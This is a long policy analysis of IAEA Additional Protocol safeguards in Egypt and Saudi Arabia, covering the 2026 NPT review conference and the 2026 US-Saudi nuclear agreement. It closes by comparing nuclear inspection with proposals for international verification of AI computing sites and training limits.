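In 2004, IAEA inspectors began asking questions at Inshas, the research center near Cairo where Egypt has two research reactors, one from the Soviet Union and one from Argentina. IAEA staff had read papers by current and former Egyptian nuclear scientists that described work Egypt had not reported.

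In February 2005 the Director General reported to the Board that Egypt had left tens of kilograms of uranium metal and uranium compounds out of its first inventory in 1982. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had irradiated small samples of uranium and thorium in its reactors and dissolved them in laboratories. Dissolving is an early step towards extracting plutonium, but they had not extracted any. Egypt had also failed to supply the design of a small pilot plant that it started for separation experiments but never finished.

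The unreported uranium came to less than a hundredth of a significant quantity. According to Daily News Egypt, the agency concluded that the research, some of which went back four decades, was not aimed at weapons and did not include enrichment. The Director General still called the repeated failures to report a matter of concern. Egypt attributed the failures to a different understanding of what it had to declare, corrected its reports and cooperated with the inspectors. The Board did not refer Egypt to the Security Council.

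By the end of 2008 the IAEA considered those questions closed, but it had a new one about particles of highly enriched uranium found in swipe samples from Inshas in 2007 and 2008. Egypt thought the particles had come in on contaminated transport containers, which is plausible because a few particles can travel on almost anything.

Egypt neglected a duty it already had under its CSA, which covered nearly all this work because it used nuclear material. South Korea's CSA likewise covered its secret experiments. A Protocol would have made Egypt's work harder to overlook, because Egypt would have had to report its research on reprocessing and inspectors could have taken swipes in any building at Inshas. Preparing the first declaration might also have prompted officials to search their own files, as it did in South Korea in the same year.

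South Korean scientists had gone further than Egypt's, but South Korea had a Protocol in force, so the IAEA could look for anything else it might have missed and later drew the broader conclusion. The IAEA still cannot draw that conclusion for Egypt, which has no Protocol in force, even though its experiments were less alarming.

The episode also casts doubt on one of Egypt's current demands. In May 2026, as the IAEA was refining how it plans inspections for each country, Egypt warned it against relying on sources of information that go beyond what the law provides. The agency found the work at Inshas by reading articles that Egyptian scientists had published. If it went back to neglecting the scientific press, that would help any government that wanted to leave something out of its declarations.

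### El Dabaa

When Aboul Gheit gave his speech, experts thought the United States might help Egypt build reactors if Egypt signed the Protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Egypt did not need to accept, because it already had offers of cooperation from Russia, China and Kazakhstan.

Egypt chose Russia, and in November 2015 the two governments agreed to build four large reactors at El Dabaa, on the Mediterranean coast, with a Russian loan of up to $25 billion and Russian fuel. Construction of the first began in July 2022, and all four are now being built. Workers set the first reactor vessel in place in November 2025. At that time, the unit was scheduled to start up in 2028.

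Russia did not make the Protocol a condition of the reactor sale, and no rule required it to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement does not cover power reactors, so an exporter can sell one to any state with a CSA. South Korea's state nuclear company is building the turbine halls under a Russian contract, while South Korean diplomats urge every state to bring a Protocol into force.

The plant should be fairly easy to inspect, because its fuel will arrive from Russia in large, countable assemblies that the CSA lets inspectors track. But the IAEA will lack a wider view of the country, which will by then have many more trained nuclear engineers.

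Once El Dabaa starts up, Egypt will join Argentina, Brazil, Belarus and Iran as states with nuclear power stations and no Protocol in force. Russia, which is building El Dabaa, also built the stations in Belarus and Iran. The United Arab Emirates accepted the Protocol while seeking American cooperation, but a supplier can press a buyer to accept it only if the buyer cannot get similar reactors elsewhere with fewer conditions.

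### The 2026 review conference

Governments argued about the Protocol's status for most of the four-week review conference in New York. Article III of the NPT requires safeguards without describing them in detail. If the standard under that article is now the CSA together with the Protocol, a state without a Protocol falls short of it, and exporters have good grounds to refuse to supply that state. If the standard is the CSA alone, such a state has met it, and an exporter who demands more is adding a condition.

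The United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), a transcript of the 4 May debate, records both positions.

| Speaker | Position on 4 May | Is the speaker's own Protocol in force? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The CSA and the Protocol together "represent the current IAEA verification standard" | Yes, in every member state |
| South Korea | All states should bring both into force without further delay | Yes |
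| Costa Rica | Exporters should demand the highest safeguards standards | Yes |
| Indonesia, for the Non-Aligned Movement | The CSA is the universal standard, and exporters should not restrict trade with states that have one | Yes |
| Libya, for the Arab Group | The Protocol is voluntary and each state's sovereign decision | Yes |
| Egypt | The CSA is the only legally binding requirement | No |

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, had held the same position for years. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to a United Nations record, it asked for a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary confidence-building measures, and warned the IAEA against turning voluntary measures into obligations.

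Indonesia and Libya both have Protocols in force, and the groups they spoke for were defending each state's right to decide. Many members of those groups have used that right to accept the Protocol. Egypt can count on the groups' support in arguing that a state may legally refuse, but their example does not help it argue that refusing is wise.

They are right on the law, since the governments that negotiated the Protocol never made signing it a duty. Given what happened in Iraq, the EU has the stronger technical argument. A government can accept both points, but a conference that has to agree on one sentence about "the standard" cannot easily record both.

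*NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an anonymous, unverified comparison of the drafts, indicates that the second version called the Protocol a "voluntary, sovereign decision" where the first had only "sovereign". That change would fit Argentina's request of 12 May, the day before the second version appeared. Both versions reportedly described the two instruments together as the "enhanced verification standard", but only for a state that already has both. According to the comparison, the conference still encouraged other states to conclude Protocols "as soon as possible", words Argentina had wanted to delete.

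States argued about conditions again on 18 May, over a paragraph on the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article IV of the treaty ties that right to Articles I and II, which ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention Article III. Japan and Cameroon wanted the paragraph to include Article III, and Australia proposed a reference to all the treaty's provisions. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that the draft repeated the treaty word for word and that additions would give an "impression of conditionality", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). Brazil and the Philippines supported Egypt, and Germany accepted its point on that paragraph.

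Japan had a good answer, that members had themselves added Article III to this passage in 1995. Three weeks earlier, Egypt had defended the 1995 resolution by telling the conference that nobody may pick and choose among the results of past conferences, but it was less committed to this other part of the 1995 package.

None of this wording took effect, because on 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus and did not put his last draft forward for adoption. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The main cause was one paragraph on Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept, according to Flatoff and Kimball. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, adds that by then the cuts had left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to the text. His list of notable last-minute deletions does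 not include the Protocol, though the EU complained at the close that the safeguards language could have been stronger, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The next review conference is in 2031. The failure to reach a new agreement suits Egypt well enough on this point, because the Protocol's status does not change, and the El Dabaa nuclear plant may be producing electricity before anyone reopens the question.

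### Principle, leverage or hedge

Egypt's consistency is the main reason to take its stated motive seriously. The governments of Hosni Mubarak, Mohamed Morsi and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi agreed on little else, but all three objected to Israel's exemption, and Morsi's staged the 2013 walkout. Egypt objected both before and after the investigation at Inshas, so embarrassment over those experiments cannot be the original reason for its policy.

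But other Arab governments have accepted the Protocol despite Israel's exemption. Jordan, which had sided with Egypt over Israel's position in the negotiation, brought its own into force in 1998, and Iraq, Kuwait and Libya have also brought theirs into force. Kuwait's delegate nonetheless criticised Israel as sharply as Egypt's did on 4 May. The UAE (2025), which has its own nuclear power station, calls the Protocol "indispensable" for assurance about undeclared work.

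Those inspectors would also mostly reassure Egypt's neighbours, several of which have no nuclear weapons and share its complaint about Israel. Refusing the inspectors has no effect on Israel's nuclear site at Dimona.

The refusal makes more sense as leverage. Egypt has not ratified the African nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, which it signed in 1996, or the treaty banning nuclear tests, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor urges it to ratify both. It has also stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and has linked that decision to Israel. Egypt probably hopes to trade its acceptance of these agreements for concessions.

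Refusing the Protocol has given Egypt little leverage, though. The American and European governments that most want Egypt to sign have not been willing to press Israel in return. Egypt's gains on the zone, including the 2010 plan and the yearly UN conference, came from the 1995 bargain and from votes and consensus in meetings where it had a say. It is hard to find anything Egypt gained by withholding its signature.

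Egypt may also want to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. In 2007 it insisted on its right to enrich uranium, and without a Protocol it could set up centrifuge workshops without telling the IAEA. Its Foreign Ministry warned in 2025 that a lack of binding disarmament measures could start a regional arms race (Ahram Online, *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons*, 2025). The warning may be sincere, but a government that wanted others to wonder about its plans would say the same thing. There is no public evidence of secret enrichment work in Egypt, and its power reactors will run on Russian fuel. This explanation therefore has the least support of the three, but Egypt refuses the inspections that could rule it out.

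Egypt could reduce the doubt about its reason for refusing, without giving up its position, by publicly promising to bring a Protocol into force on the day Israel puts all its nuclear plants under safeguards. If Israel is the real obstacle, Egypt would lose nothing by making this promise, and the governments that want Egypt's signature would have a reason to talk to Israel.

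## Saudi Arabia: a bilateral substitute in 2026

Egypt bought its reactors from Russia, which did not ask for a Protocol. Saudi Arabia wanted an agreement with the United States, which had required the Protocol of its nuclear partners since George W. Bush's presidency. After more than a decade of talks, the United States dropped the requirement for Saudi Arabia, and the two governments wrote their own inspection agreement. It uses many of the Protocol's rules, but only where the two countries work together.

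### The end of an exemption

Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, and the IAEA published its comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) in 2009. The agreement came with a small quantities protocol, which exempted Saudi Arabia from routine inspections. That suited a country with no nuclear industry. But Saudi Arabia kept the exemption while an Argentine company built a research reactor there and, according to the Arms Control Association, was slow to act on repeated IAEA requests to change it. It gave up the exemption in 2024. The reactor is finished but has no fuel. Neither Argentina nor Saudi Arabia has an Additional Protocol, so the Protocol's rules on reporting equipment exports did not apply to the reactor sale.

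Saudi Arabia has much larger plans. A 2017 program calls for two large power reactors, and the government has chosen a site at Duwaiheen, near the borders with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the country would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enriched uranium for export. The commercial case for that is weak, since mining some of the Saudi deposits would be "severely uneconomic", according to an international survey of uranium resources.

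Other governments worry because of what Saudi leaders have said about Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible", and the foreign minister said something similar in 2022. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations, but two matters that the American government recorded in its assessment to Congress remain unresolved. Saudi Arabia denied reports that it had worked with China on a plant for turning ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and it declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah.

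With a Protocol in force, Saudi Arabia would have to declare a yellowcake plant, and the IAEA could ask to visit al Uyaynah. Under the CSA alone, Saudi Arabia could legally leave the plant undeclared, as Iraq could with Al Qaim.

### What Saudi Arabia refused

American negotiators wanted Saudi Arabia to accept the Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing. Robert Einhorn, a former US official, wrote in *US-Saudi civil nuclear negotiations* (2018) that earlier talks had reached a stalemate over enrichment. The Biden administration resumed the talks partly because Saudi Arabia had made nuclear cooperation a condition for normal relations with Israel, according to Brookings. Just Security cites press reports that in 2023 the United States offered to run an enrichment plant on Saudi soil. The attack on Israel that October halted the talks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists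 (2026).

One unusual reason Saudi officials have given for refusing the Protocol is that it would let non-Muslims into the holy sites the kingdom looks after, according to *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, the Center on Global Energy Policy's collection of comments by Columbia University scholars. The Protocol already largely addresses this objection, since a state that cannot admit inspectors to such a place may satisfy them by other means. The IAEA could also send Muslim inspectors.

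The holy sites are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The terms Saudi Arabia later accepted are better evidence of what it minded.

### The agreement of July 2026

Under a provision passed with the 2020 defence budget, the executive branch cannot send Congress the assessment that every new 123 agreement needs if the partner has no Protocol, unless the president waives the rule and explains why. The Trump administration sent its explanation for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, had once written a Senate bill with the Democrat Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Protocol and renounce enrichment. Donald Trump himself told the IAEA's members in 2020 that all countries should adopt the Protocol.

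| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The two governments announce a framework, and the administration tells Congress that it will not require the Protocol |
| 16 July 2026 | Trump formally approves the agreement |
| 20 and 22 July | The two energy ministers sign, and Trump announces the agreement |
| 23 July | Trump says that it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel |
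| 24 August | The administration sends the texts to Congress |
| September | House Democrats propose a measure to strike the agreement down |
| 15 October | Senators Jeff Merkley and Markey introduce a resolution of disapproval |
| 1 December | The two senators expect a vote within days |

The signing dates come from Davenport (2026), *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. Congress received the 123 agreement, the bilateral safeguards agreement and an unclassified assessment of the proliferation risks. It also received a classified assessment and two confidential letters.

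### The safeguards text and the Protocol compared

The IAEA, not American officials, will carry out the inspections under the bilateral agreement, which supplements Saudi Arabia's CSA. The additional rules apply at "covered sites", where all enrichment, conversion, fuel-making and reprocessing under the 123 agreement must take place, along with the related research. The table follows the Arms Control Association's reading of the text. The association restated its objections in a November brief urging senators to vote against the deal.

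| Point | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Every nuclear site in the country | Sites where the two countries cooperate |
| Undeclared places | Inspectors may ask to visit if they have a question | No clear right to visit |
| Research without nuclear material | The state reports it wherever it takes place, with looser rules for private research | No access to separate laboratories, such as a centrifuge development site |
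| Making nuclear equipment | The state reports 15 listed activities | The state reports only work related to the 123 agreement |
| Mines and ore plants | The state reports them, and inspectors may visit | Apparently outside the agreement if Saudi Arabia works alone |
| Wide-area sampling | Possible once the Board approves the method | None |
| Sampling at a nuclear site | Yes | Yes, at covered sites |
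| Notice | 24 hours, or two where inspectors are already on site | The same, at covered sites |
| First declaration | Within 180 days, then yearly updates | The same |

The text's most important omission is a right for the IAEA to visit undeclared places. If a visit to a covered site leaves the IAEA with a question, the two governments must consult the agency immediately on how to resolve it "without delay". This only requires consultation, and the Arms Control Association reads it as giving no access elsewhere. The IAEA could still request a special inspection under the CSA, the tool that failed in North Korea.

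The next gap is in research and workshops, where centrifuge work is easy to hide. Saudi engineers could develop centrifuges without uranium, in a building with no American involvement, and never have to report it. Mines matter too, because unreported uranium from Al Qaim fed Iraq's program. Saudi ore is poor, but a government that wants uranium for a secret purpose doesn't need to mine it at a profit.

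The objection about wide-area sampling matters little by comparison, because even under a Saudi Protocol inspectors could not use the method until the Board approved it.

Iraq provides a rough test of this arrangement. If it had signed a similar agreement in 1990 with a foreign partner working at Tuwaitha, and the whole research center had counted as a covered site, inspectors could have asked to see other buildings there at two hours' notice. They would probably have found some of the secret laboratory work. But the agreement would not have given them a right to information about Al Qaim or to visit Rashdiya, Al Furat and Tarmiya, because the partner was not involved in those sites.

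In its own assessment, the administration similarly presents the agreement as giving "added confidence" against the possible *diversion* of material, which safeguards were already fairly good at detecting before 1991.

Saudi Arabia held out for longer notice in 1997, but it accepted the Protocol's notice periods in 2026. It also agreed to environmental sampling, building descriptions and a ten-year plan. So it does not seem to object much to intrusive inspection of places it has named. But it kept inspection of unnamed places out of the agreement, along with work it does without the United States.

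### The case that it is good enough

About 140 states without nuclear weapons have accepted a stronger standard, so it is hard to defend the claim by the energy secretary, Chris Wright, that the two agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". More careful defenders of the agreements argue that the combined package controls the risk in other ways.

In July, Richard Nephew worried, based on press reports, that Saudi Arabia might acquire sensitive technology without adequate inspection. He became more positive after reading the agreement, as he explains in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew 2026). The agreement sets up a two-year joint study of enrichment but does not grant a right to enrich. The study must consider proliferation risk as well as economics, and it also covers conversion, the chemical step that makes feed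 for centrifuges. If enrichment followed, it would be limited to 5 percent, and a second study could raise the limit to just under 20 percent. The United States may not hand over restricted data, which includes centrifuge designs.

Only his third point bears on inspections. Saudi Arabia appears to have promised to build its nuclear program with American suppliers, which gives Washington something close to a veto over it. If every nuclear plant in the country is a joint project, the safeguards agreement covers them all, and its narrow scope does no harm.

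There are two difficulties with this. First, the public text lets the two governments add any company to the list of approved suppliers, and reporting on one of the confidential letters suggests that Saudi Arabia may turn to foreign firms if they offer better terms. Second, the Wall Street Journal reported that if the study advises against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. The extra inspections would presumably not cover that enrichment.

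The second difficulty would remain even if the promise had no loopholes, because exclusivity covers only the program that Saudi Arabia acknowledges. A government building a secret plant would not invite Westinghouse, the American reactor company, to take part or list the plant as a covered site. Only a right to inspect other locations would help detect such a plant, which is why another contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's collection concludes that the IAEA will be unable to draw the broader conclusion for Saudi Arabia.

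Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has been more positive, describing the arrangement as "added layers of very stringent verification" (quoted in Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). He is right that it adds something to the CSA. But he has to work with both governments, one of them the IAEA's most important member, and could hardly have called it a poor substitute in public. His remark doesn't establish whether the added verification is where it is needed.

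### The Emirati precedent

Critics compare the Saudi agreement with the one the United States signed with the United Arab Emirates in 2009. The Emirates accepted the Protocol and legally committed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, relying on the world market for fuel. American officials and legislators came to call this the "gold standard".

The label has caused confusion because some people use it for the renunciation alone and others for both commitments. Menton treats the two commitments separately. The United States has 26 agreements of this kind in force, and only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the full standard. The administration can therefore fairly say that most of its partners never renounced enrichment. But Wright seemed to apply the same figure to the Protocol when he told reporters that only two partners had accepted it. Menton points out that all of them have except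 Argentina and Brazil, which have ABACC.

Dropping the Protocol was a departure from nearly all American practice, while the ban on enrichment, which was also dropped, had been part of only the strictest. Saudi Arabia does not share inspectors with any neighbour.

The Emirates' acceptance of the strictest terms is weaker evidence of American leverage than it appears because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Emirates volunteered for them. Saudi Arabia refused the same terms even after watching its neighbour build a successful nuclear power program under them, which now supplies about a quarter of Emirati electricity.

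The Emirates' agreement also has a clause that lets them reopen it if another state in the region gets more generous terms from the United States. The Saudi deal may well trigger that clause. If it does, the Emirates' renunciation of enrichment would be at more risk than their Additional Protocol, which is a separate agreement with the IAEA that the Emirati government calls indispensable.

### Why the supplier gave way

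Saudi Arabia could have bought reactors from suppliers outside the United States. Its nuclear company asked for bids for the first two from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO. Menton notes that China and Russia dominate the market and have not historically asked for the same assurances as the United States. The suppliers' rules would have allowed any of the four companies to sell a power reactor to a country with only a CSA, as Russia's sale at El Dabaa had shown.

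An American refusal would therefore probably have left Saudi Arabia with reactors, no Protocol and no American say in its nuclear program. The best argument for the deal is that the 123 agreement at least requires American consent before Saudi Arabia enriches or reprocesses American material, or passes it on. One of the Columbia scholars describes the choice as American participation or a program that someone else supplies, since Saudi Arabia was not going to go without nuclear power.

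The argument is much weaker for enrichment. Neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, though both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, members should not sell the technology to a country without a Protocol or a regional equivalent. Rosatom also prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of a reactor, and would lose money if a customer made its own. Another Columbia scholar mentions Pakistan as a possible partner, which is a more plausible worry. But on the whole, the United States made a concession on enrichment, where it had the fewest competitors.

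Washington had also become more eager to sell nuclear technology. An Associated Press story carried by PBS reported that the administration told Congress it wanted 20 nuclear deals and blamed "failed policies of inaction and indecision" for its competitors' gains. The administration has announced an $80 billion investment in the American nuclear industry, including nearly $18 billion in loans to Westinghouse, and Saudi Arabia would be an obvious customer. The Columbia scholars say that Iran's attacks on the Gulf states had also given Washington a reason to reassure those states. Senator Lindsey Graham, who had long tied nuclear cooperation to relations with Israel, died on 11 July, days before the signing.

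A seller in that position cannot easily threaten to walk away, and it may not get the reactor sales it wants. The Bush administration made similar promises about reactor sales when it negotiated its agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that deal was concluded in 2008.

The president appeared willing to risk the deal over only one condition, Saudi recognition of Israel, which is not in the text. According to the AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), White House officials still insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords, and Saudi officials have avoided arguing about it. Leaving out the Protocol reflected the president's priorities as well as market pressure.

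### Congress and the Board

Congress's 90-day review began in August, and members of both parties were uneasy about the deal. Republican senator John Barrasso warned that it could make it harder to get Iran to give up enrichment, and fellow Republican John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with it. At a press conference on 1 December, Markey called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" in the Middle East (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, Reuters, 2026).

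Markey and Merkley expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next. Zengerle thought the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. If it did, Trump could veto it, and opponents would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. On 3 December AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

The next Congress may be a bigger obstacle. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Congress can attach conditions to exports after an agreement has taken effect, as it once did with China. Some critics prefer conditions to rejection. In September, 24 nonproliferation experts asked Congress to either oppose the agreement or put conditions on it. In *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (Brookings, 2026), Einhorn argued for approving it with measures to reduce the risks.

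If Congress required a Protocol before any American company could export a reactor, Saudi Arabia could go back to its four bidders, and the condition would amount to rejecting the agreement more slowly. Requiring a Protocol only before the transfer of enrichment technology would be easier to sustain, because the United States has already endorsed that rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Saudi Arabia would struggle to find the technology elsewhere on better terms.

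The IAEA's Board of Governors must also approve the safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work can start. The United States was among the strongest supporters of the rule that a state with a CSA must accept the whole Protocol or none of it. The bilateral agreement avoids that rule by applying some of the Protocol's measures under another name. One of the Columbia scholars suggests that governors should ask whether the IAEA gains anything by taking part in a weaker process.

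Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, expects other exporters to "cut deals with their friends as well" (CISAC, *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times*). Iran, which has long objected to being held to stricter rules than other states, will also have a new argument against accepting the Protocol. A more hopeful view in the Columbia collection is that copies of the Saudi text might improve on the status quo. They could do so in Egypt, which has only a CSA, if a future supplier asked for the same terms. They would not do so in a country planning its first reactor that might otherwise have accepted the full Protocol but can now ask its supplier for the Saudi version.

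## Proposals for inspecting AI computing sites

Saudi Arabia accepted intrusive inspection of the places it named and kept inspectors out of everywhere else. Researchers who want international inspection of AI also have to find a way to get inspectors into sites that governments haven't named, and those governments are much more powerful than Saudi Arabia's.

Proposals for inspecting AI focus on "compute", the specialised chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Developers need thousands of these chips to build a leading model. The chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories, so inspectors could count and watch them much as they do nuclear material. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by scientific advisers to the United Nations, suggested that trusted checks on the most advanced AI could be one of the best ways to reduce its risks. No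 international body has the power to make these checks, but several proposals describe what a compute monitoring agency would need from states.

### What the proposals ask of states

The fullest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of 15 articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty would stop all states from building such AI until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) restates the plan.

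The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than some leading models of 2025 needed, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, examine how compliance with AI rules could be checked, leaving the rules themselves to governments. They cover only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips running for several months. An Oxford-led group, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), addresses a harder version of the problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assuming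 that developers will learn to train models across many small sites and that armies will want to use AI for secret work.

These three opinions are not independent, because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher of MIRI also co-wrote the Oxford one.

The table lists the Additional Protocol's main powers next to their nearest equivalents in these proposals. Model weights are the files that hold a trained model.

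| Power in the Protocol | Equivalent for compute | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded declarations | Registers of chips and data centers, with updates every 90 days and 14 days' notice before chips move | Stricter than the Protocol's yearly updates |
| Complementary access | Visits to suspected sites within 24 hours | Wider access on site, but the United States or China could block a visit |
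| Managed access | Tests on model weights that reveal only the result | Unfinished technology |

All three groups draw on the IAEA. Baker and colleagues adapted the agency's own framework. Inspectors would check that owners' declarations of their computing are accurate and complete. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA practice throughout, but some of their precedents are weaker than they appear. They cite the Additional Protocol as a precedent for interviewing AI researchers, although its list of what inspectors may do does not mention interviews. The IAEA interviewed former weapons staff in South Africa because the government chose to allow it. Scher and colleagues also cite the special inspection that the IAEA demanded in North Korea, which North Korea refused.

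### Suspected sites

The draft treaty comes closest to complementary access. Any member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would have stopped the convoy at Falluja in 1991. Inspectors would not have to begin by collecting samples, as they must at undeclared places under the Protocol.

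But the Executive Council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. For these two states, which matter most, the proposal is therefore weaker than both the IAEA's rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections. The IAEA's Secretariat can request complementary access without a vote, and a challenge inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of its governing council votes to stop it.

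They rely on other sources to make up for this. Each of the two governments would use its intelligence services to run its own verification effort, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and would check that declared chips had not gone to hidden sites. Harack and colleagues leave the search for undeclared sites largely to governments' own intelligence.

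The IAEA seems to have relied on governments for intelligence in the same way before 1991, and none warned it about Iraq's secret nuclear program. This reliance is safer for AI computing sites, because the United States and China have strong reasons to watch each other's data centers. But intelligence can only raise a suspicion, and inspectors still have to enter the site to confirm it.

This part of the system matters because, as Baker and colleagues explain, a government that wants to cheat will do it wherever it is least likely to get caught. A system is therefore roughly as good as its weakest check. Iraq left its declared fuel alone and built its main plants where inspectors weren't looking.

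### How small a secret site could be

The difficulty depends on how much computing the agreement allows, and the draft treaty gives enough figures to work this out. If chips run at half their top speed, which its authors consider realistic but optimistic, one H100 would need about 11,700 days to perform 10^24 operations. Therefore:

days to reach the limit = 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in 12 days, 100 would take about four months, and 32 would take a year. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. A hundred H100s use about 70 kilowatts before cooling, which would be easy to miss in a factory or a university.

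The draft gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 chips, but according to its appendix, the smallest ones are expected to take two years. An honest government would probably miss the deadline, and inspectors would struggle to tell it from one that was hiding clusters.

The initial count of chips would also be inaccurate. The paper estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That is a tenfold range, whereas nuclear inspectors worry about a few missing kilograms of plutonium. Even 100,000 H100s at one site could reach the limit in under three hours.

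A higher threshold makes the search much easier. Five thousand chips running for three months, which Baker and colleagues would count as large-scale, would perform nearly 40 times as many operations as the draft treaty allows. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a site that size.

But a threshold based on computing goes out of date as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 40 times the draft's limit today would fall within the limit in a little over three years. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium doesn't go out of date in this way, because the amount a bomb needs depends on physics.

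The RAND report accepts that inspection cannot hold back any particular ability forever. It aims to monitor the most advanced models so that others have time to prepare defences. MIRI would address this limit by restricting research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) develops that part of the plan, arguing that if only compute were controlled, progress could continue through data and algorithms. The restrictions would also cover research that could defeat inspection, such as ways of training a model across scattered machines.

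This would take inspectors much further than the Additional Protocol does, since the Protocol exempts basic science. I think many governments that might accept a chip register would refuse to let foreign officials question their scientists. If MIRI is right that the register is of little use without those interviews, the proposal needs both, which makes it much harder to get governments to agree.

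### Protecting model weights

At Resende, Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels but let inspectors look at the pipes. This worked because inspectors could see what they most needed to without seeing the centrifuges, which Brazil most wanted to hide.

Inspection is harder to reconcile with secrecy at AI computing sites than at nuclear ones. An inspector can count chips without learning much, but to check that they are not training a banned model, the inspector needs to know what they are calculating, which is what the company wants to protect. A leak would also do harm sooner, because a rival who copied model weights could use the model as soon as there were chips to run it on, while one who copied a centrifuge design would still need years to build the machines.

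Harack and colleagues propose a way round this, in four steps:

- Hardware in the company's data center produces a short code from the data it processes. The code reveals nothing about the data but will match only that data.
- The company later sends the data itself, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both governments have helped to build and guard.
- The neutral center checks that the data match the earlier code, so the company cannot substitute something harmless.
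- The center runs the other side's tests on the data and releases only the results.

The company never sees the tests, and the inspectors never see the model weights. Baker and colleagues describe similar arrangements. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that tools like these could make AI rules credible without exposing what states or companies want to keep secret.

The Oxford group judges that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The RAND group expects states to find ways around the technical checks until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now and as having the strongest precedent in earlier treaties, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A new agency could therefore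 count chips now but could not reliably check what they were being used for.

In the meantime, the draft treaty says that if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. Sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair. These sites could also become the easiest places to cheat, since each government would want to decide which of its own sites are sensitive.

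### When a state refuses

The IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council, but that achieved little in North Korea's case. The draft treaty has much harsher penalties. A state would have five days to answer a concern about its conduct. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a banned project, even in a state outside the treaty, could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other members would have promised not to retaliate. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters first.

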